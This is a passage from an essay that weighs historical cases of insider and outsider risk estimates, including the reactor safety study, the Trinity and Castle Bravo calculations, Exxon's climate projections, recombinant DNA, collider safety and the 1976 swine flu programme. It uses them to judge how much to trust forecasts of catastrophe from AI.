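In 1977, after critics attacked the study, the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not say whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainty. The team had allowed for its accident probabilities to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which would put the highest plausible rate at 1 in 4,000. The observed rate of 1 in 3,700 is slightly higher.

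One of the reviewers' main complaints was that the team had handled common-cause failures badly. These are failures in which one event disables several safety systems. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, both fail about 1 time in 900.

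Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. The Fukushima accident was evidence for their views on both earthquakes and common-cause failures.

Three Mile Island was a different kind of failure, because the analysts had foreseen such an accident but the regulator had done too little about it. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of cooling water and human error as important dangers, and the 1978 reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. In March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency supply.

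The study's executive summary also reassured the public more than the evidence justified. It compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, and said it was "unlikely that an accident was overlooked" that would significantly change the overall risk. According to the NRC's own history of the study, some officials had wanted to prove reactors safe, and the summary's confident tone hid the uncertainty in the calculations. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. In a January 1979 policy statement, about ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

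The electricity industry was even more optimistic. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, also reviewed the 1975 figures. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The worldwide record suggests they were too optimistic by a factor of more than five, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include four. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all studies have found that the industry's standard method greatly underestimates the risk of accidents.

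### Two calculations about bombs

During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that an explosion might heat the air enough to start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took his concern to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that the reaction wouldn't happen.

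Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, a year after the first bombs exploded. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy into the air, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. A fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. When unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger greatest, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily when they collide. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that a nuclear bomb can't create the conditions such a fire would need. Even so, the three physicists ended their report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support.

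The insiders were right, but the world's survival is poor evidence that such checks are reliable, because nobody would be alive to record a failure. Their argument is a better reason to trust them. They found that the fire could not spread even under very pessimistic assumptions, so they did not need to know exactly how nitrogen behaves.

In March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected at most 5 megatons and got more than 15, John Clark (2001) recalls in a mailing-list post. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the bomb's lithium, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it produced large amounts of extra fusion fuel. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

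Experts in the same field made both calculations, and both depended on how nuclei react at extreme temperatures. But the bomb designers made a best estimate, which one neglected reaction could make badly wrong. An insider's assurance therefore deserves more trust when it is based on a physical limit than on a list of everything the insider thinks could happen. No theory yet sets a comparable limit on what a future AI system could do.

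### What Exxon's scientists knew

The best-measured gap between private estimates and public statements is at oil companies. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every available global temperature projection that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers, and compared them with the warming that followed. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

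On average, Exxon's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, and 18 projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C. Exxon's scientists also expected human influence on the climate to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

The company's leaders told the public something else. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 internal memo had recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science. Yet the company's own scientists had reported a margin of error of about 21%, close to the 16% reported by independent researchers, and had never suggested that there might be no warming.

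Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against the industry. They also chose ExxonMobil partly because it had actively attacked climate science, so its record may be worse than other companies'. But they scored the projections with methods that other researchers had already applied to academic models, and anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

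Independent scientists published projections as good as Exxon's at the time, so the Exxon case doesn't show that insiders knew more than outsiders. Exxon's scientists also published projections, in the five published papers. A government could have ignored the company's public statements and got equally good projections from a university. Governments can rely less on outsiders for AI, because outsiders often can't examine the most capable models until a company releases them.

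Tobacco companies behaved in much the same way. In 1963 a lawyer for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive and six others from the industry told the US Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major American companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

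### How AI companies differ

NASA's managers, the oil company and the tobacco companies all described their products as safer than their technical staff believed. Someone who had only the public statements should have assumed the danger was greater than stated. That rule fails for AI, because some company leaders publicly give high estimates. Multiplying Amodei's 25% by the reactor study's error of 5.4 would give an impossible probability of 135%. AI companies have reasons both to stress danger and to play it down, so readers can't correct their public statements by always adjusting in the same direction.

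The older rule still applies to narrower claims. A company that wants to release a model has the same motive to call it safe as NASA had to call a flight safe, even if the company's chief executive worries about AI in general. The company may also repeat NASA's mistake of treating each release that goes well as evidence that the next one will too.

AI companies' technical staff have less evidence or theory to go on than the insiders who did well in these cases. Ullian could count thousands of rocket flights, Exxon's scientists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat, and the physicists of 1946 could compare energy gained with energy lost. Rasmussen's team had to use limited data on reactor parts to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened in the reactors it studied, and its figure was probably several times too low. People estimating the chance of an AI takeover have neither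 past cases nor a settled theory, so their errors could easily be larger, in either direction.

These cases may also make insiders look more complacent than they usually are. Investigators look for old estimates after a disaster, and lawyers look for them to argue that a company hid a danger. When insiders overestimate a risk and nothing happens, hardly anyone checks the estimate later. These cases are therefore better evidence about which insiders to ask than about how much to raise their estimates.

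Feynman learned most by comparing managers' estimates with engineers', and the same comparison would be useful inside AI companies. The LEAP panel has too few members from the leading companies to provide it. An anonymous survey of several hundred technical staff, all asked about the same definition of catastrophe by the same date, would show whether company leaders' public estimates are higher or lower than those of their staff.

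## Outside warnings about earlier technologies

NASA's managers and the oil and tobacco companies understated dangers. People who raise alarms can overstate them, and their record matters to anyone deciding how far to trust AI risk specialists. Some people who warned about earlier technologies were outsiders, while others worked on the technology themselves.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join it to DNA from another species. To copy this "recombinant" DNA, they wanted to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, called him to object. According to the National Library of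 Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

Three years later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", but every laboratory complied.

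In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safeguards. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts four or five votes against the final statement. Two came from James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, though Cohen objected that he hadn't seen the final wording.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued rules in 1976 that matched precautions to the suspected danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and compulsory showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

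The NIH could amend the rules as evidence came in, but Fredrickson, its director at the time, says it did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for some experiments with one strain of *E. coli*. About 80% of all studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Evidence was one reason for relaxing the rules, but companies were also eager to use the technique, and governments worried about foreign competition.

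Berg and Singer (1995), two of Asilomar's organisers, accept in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the people who had seen no danger were right. Scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and had learned that genes also move between species in nature. Even one million harmless experiments would imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm was below about 3 in a million per experiment. Precautions can't explain this record, because by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the Asilomar fears "greatly overstated", but add that the NIH has tightened its rules in some areas and loosened them in others.

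Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the harm that never came, since the participants couldn't have known that it wouldn't. That is fair to them as decision-makers, but finding out how often worried specialists are right requires looking at outcomes. In this case the worried specialists were wrong, though a layperson in 1975 would have had trouble telling whether to believe them or the specialists who weren't worried.

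The false alarm did fairly little harm. The pause lasted seven months, and although it set off years of political argument, Congress passed no law against the research. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments while a citizens' board studied them, then let them resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. But when Berg was asked in 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again, he said he didn't know, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

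AI companies can copy part of this approach by testing models in closed environments and relaxing the limits if nothing goes wrong. But a million harmless tests of today's models would be much weaker evidence about a more capable model than a million harmless experiments with the same bacteria were about the next experiment.

### Forecasts of biological attacks

The 1974 letter gave no probabilities, so nobody can score its accuracy. But in a study by the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up these probabilities to get the number of attacks they implied, and compared the totals with the single attack that apparently took place.

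The table shows how surprising so few attacks would be if each total were correct. It assumes that attacks happen independently of one another.

| Estimates added up | Expected attacks | Chance of one attack or none |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.23 | 65% |
| Middle | 2.75 | 24% |
| Highest | 5.4 | 3% |

The highest estimates were probably too high, but one attack is quite compatible with the middle ones. If attacks tend to cluster, because groups copy each other or learn the same technique, the evidence against any of the estimates is even weaker.

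Clancy treats the result as modest support for superforecasters, since their median in the 2022 tournament was about as low as the estimates of the least worried fifth of the experts. But no superforecasters answered Ackerman's questions. The error is also far too small to explain the disagreement about extinction. The experts' annual estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens was 143 times the superforecasters', and dividing it by the same factor of 2.75 would still leave it 52 times as high.

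### The Large Hadron Collider

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had worried that an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. A third fear was that a collision might tip space into a lower energy state, destroying everything in a bubble that spread at the speed of light.

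Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can produce. But a dangerous particle made this way might fly off too quickly to do damage, while one made in a collider could stay put. In RHIC's safety case, physicists therefore also considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any dangerous particles from these collisions would eventually end up inside stars and destroy them. From the rate at which stars explode, the physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

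Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full chance is

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

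An argument can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, like the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb. Or the calculations may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. RHIC's safety case had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

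The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) contained a flaw. RHIC had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody can observe their own planet's destruction. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year.

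The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built their 2008 case for the Large Hadron Collider in layers:

1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago.
3. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

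If each layer had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a million. The failures are not fully independent, because all three layers rely on much of the same physics, but the layers are still a real improvement on a single argument.

Giddings and Mangano put no probability on disaster in their paper, but Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues' formula shows why nobody should take such a number at face value. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something important is small, but it is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

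Ord and colleagues went further and concluded that the safety report alone did not justify switching the machine on. With 6.5 billion people at stake, if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was.

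This conclusion depends heavily on a number they admit nobody can estimate. Most flaws in an argument don't make its conclusion false. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw in RHIC's safety case, for example, the calculated risk went down. If a flaw in the newer case would carry only a one in a million chance of disaster, the expected deaths would be fewer than one. The collider has since run without causing a disaster, but it would very probably have run safely even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

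The chance that an argument is flawed matters most for the smallest forecasts about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. A forecaster who sees a 1% chance that their reasons for dismissing the danger are badly mistaken, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction by 2030 if they are, should say at least 1 in 100,000. A similar correction would hardly change the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. Some superforecasters may have already allowed for being wrong, so correcting their forecasts would count the same doubt twice.

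### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so researchers have tried to count them. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. It accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk wasn't real. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, lists the verdicts on all 88 cases.

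| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

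The definition is a big reason the number of false alarms is small. Showing that something is harmless is very hard, so a suspected risk can stay "unsettled" indefinitely. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. The definition also requires that a government acted, which makes sense for a study of regulation but excludes some plainly mistaken warnings. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but this case doesn't count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

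*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) argues that the team called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes or deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. Real risks can also be smaller than the warnings about them. Acid rain, for example, counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, but most American forests showed no known harm.

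The share of warnings that were right depends on how the unsettled and unregulated ones are counted. Without the 13 cases of partial or competing risks, the table has 75 warnings. If all the unsettled and unregulated ones were wrong, 28 of the 75 (37%) were right. If all of those were right, the share is 95%. Neither percentage applies to warnings in general, because the team started with a list of warnings that somebody had already called false.

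The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, whose second volume includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter, has the opposite problem. Every case in the first volume, published in 2001, was a warning that governments had ignored and that proved right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. The collection shows that ignoring warnings can do great harm, but it can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors picked cases in which harm had followed. Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings has little support, because it compares four false alarms that passed a strict test with a collection of ignored warnings that wasn't drawn from the same set of cases.

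### A false alarm can be a good bet

The swine flu case shows why counting the warnings that came true is a poor way to judge the people who gave them. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The country's leading flu experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million.

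About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine could not have prevented it, because the virus didn't reappear elsewhere in the world that winter either. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and the government stopped the programme.

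The experts were wrong about what would happen, but their advice may still have been sound. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent all of that damage, a 2% chance of a repeat was enough to justify spending $135 million. An official who acted on every such risk would be right to do so, but would seem wrong 49 times out of 50. Similarly, if AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction is right, there is a 97% chance that humanity survives and their warnings look mistaken.

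One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Dr Sencer, who ran the federal disease agency, thought distributing it at that point would take too long. Two studies, one on volunteers in England and one on monkeys, had also indicated that the virus was mild. If the government had taken these doubts more seriously, it could have kept most of the protection at a lower cost. Acting on a small risk therefore doesn't require the most drastic response.

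### What the histories leave out

People remember warnings that came before a disaster and forget most of the others. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 warnings come true, and historians write about 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950, a reader will conclude that half of all warnings are right, when the true figure is 5%. The opposite bias can also occur, since critics of regulation collect scares that came to nothing.

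A precaution that works can make the warning behind it look false. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and Imperiale and Casadevall note that there is no documented case since then of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty may have prevented attacks, or few governments may ever have wanted to make one. The warnings about recombinant DNA are easier to judge because scientists dropped most of the precautions and still saw no harm. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell whether the slowdown was necessary unless someone else builds the same systems without slowing down.

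If a warning of extinction came true, no one would survive to record it. Suppose that ten technologies each carried a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. Humanity would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten, and if it did, historians would report that all past warnings of extinction had been false. The warnings about the collider and the burning atmosphere therefore can't establish that people who warn of extinction are usually wrong, even though they have been wrong every time so far.

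We can also learn little about superforecasters from these cases, because none includes a forecast from one. The disputes over recombinant DNA and the swine flu vaccine were mostly between specialists. A good generalist in 1976 might have noticed the English and monkey studies and doubted that an epidemic was coming, or might have agreed with the experts because earlier flu strains on record had always caused epidemics.
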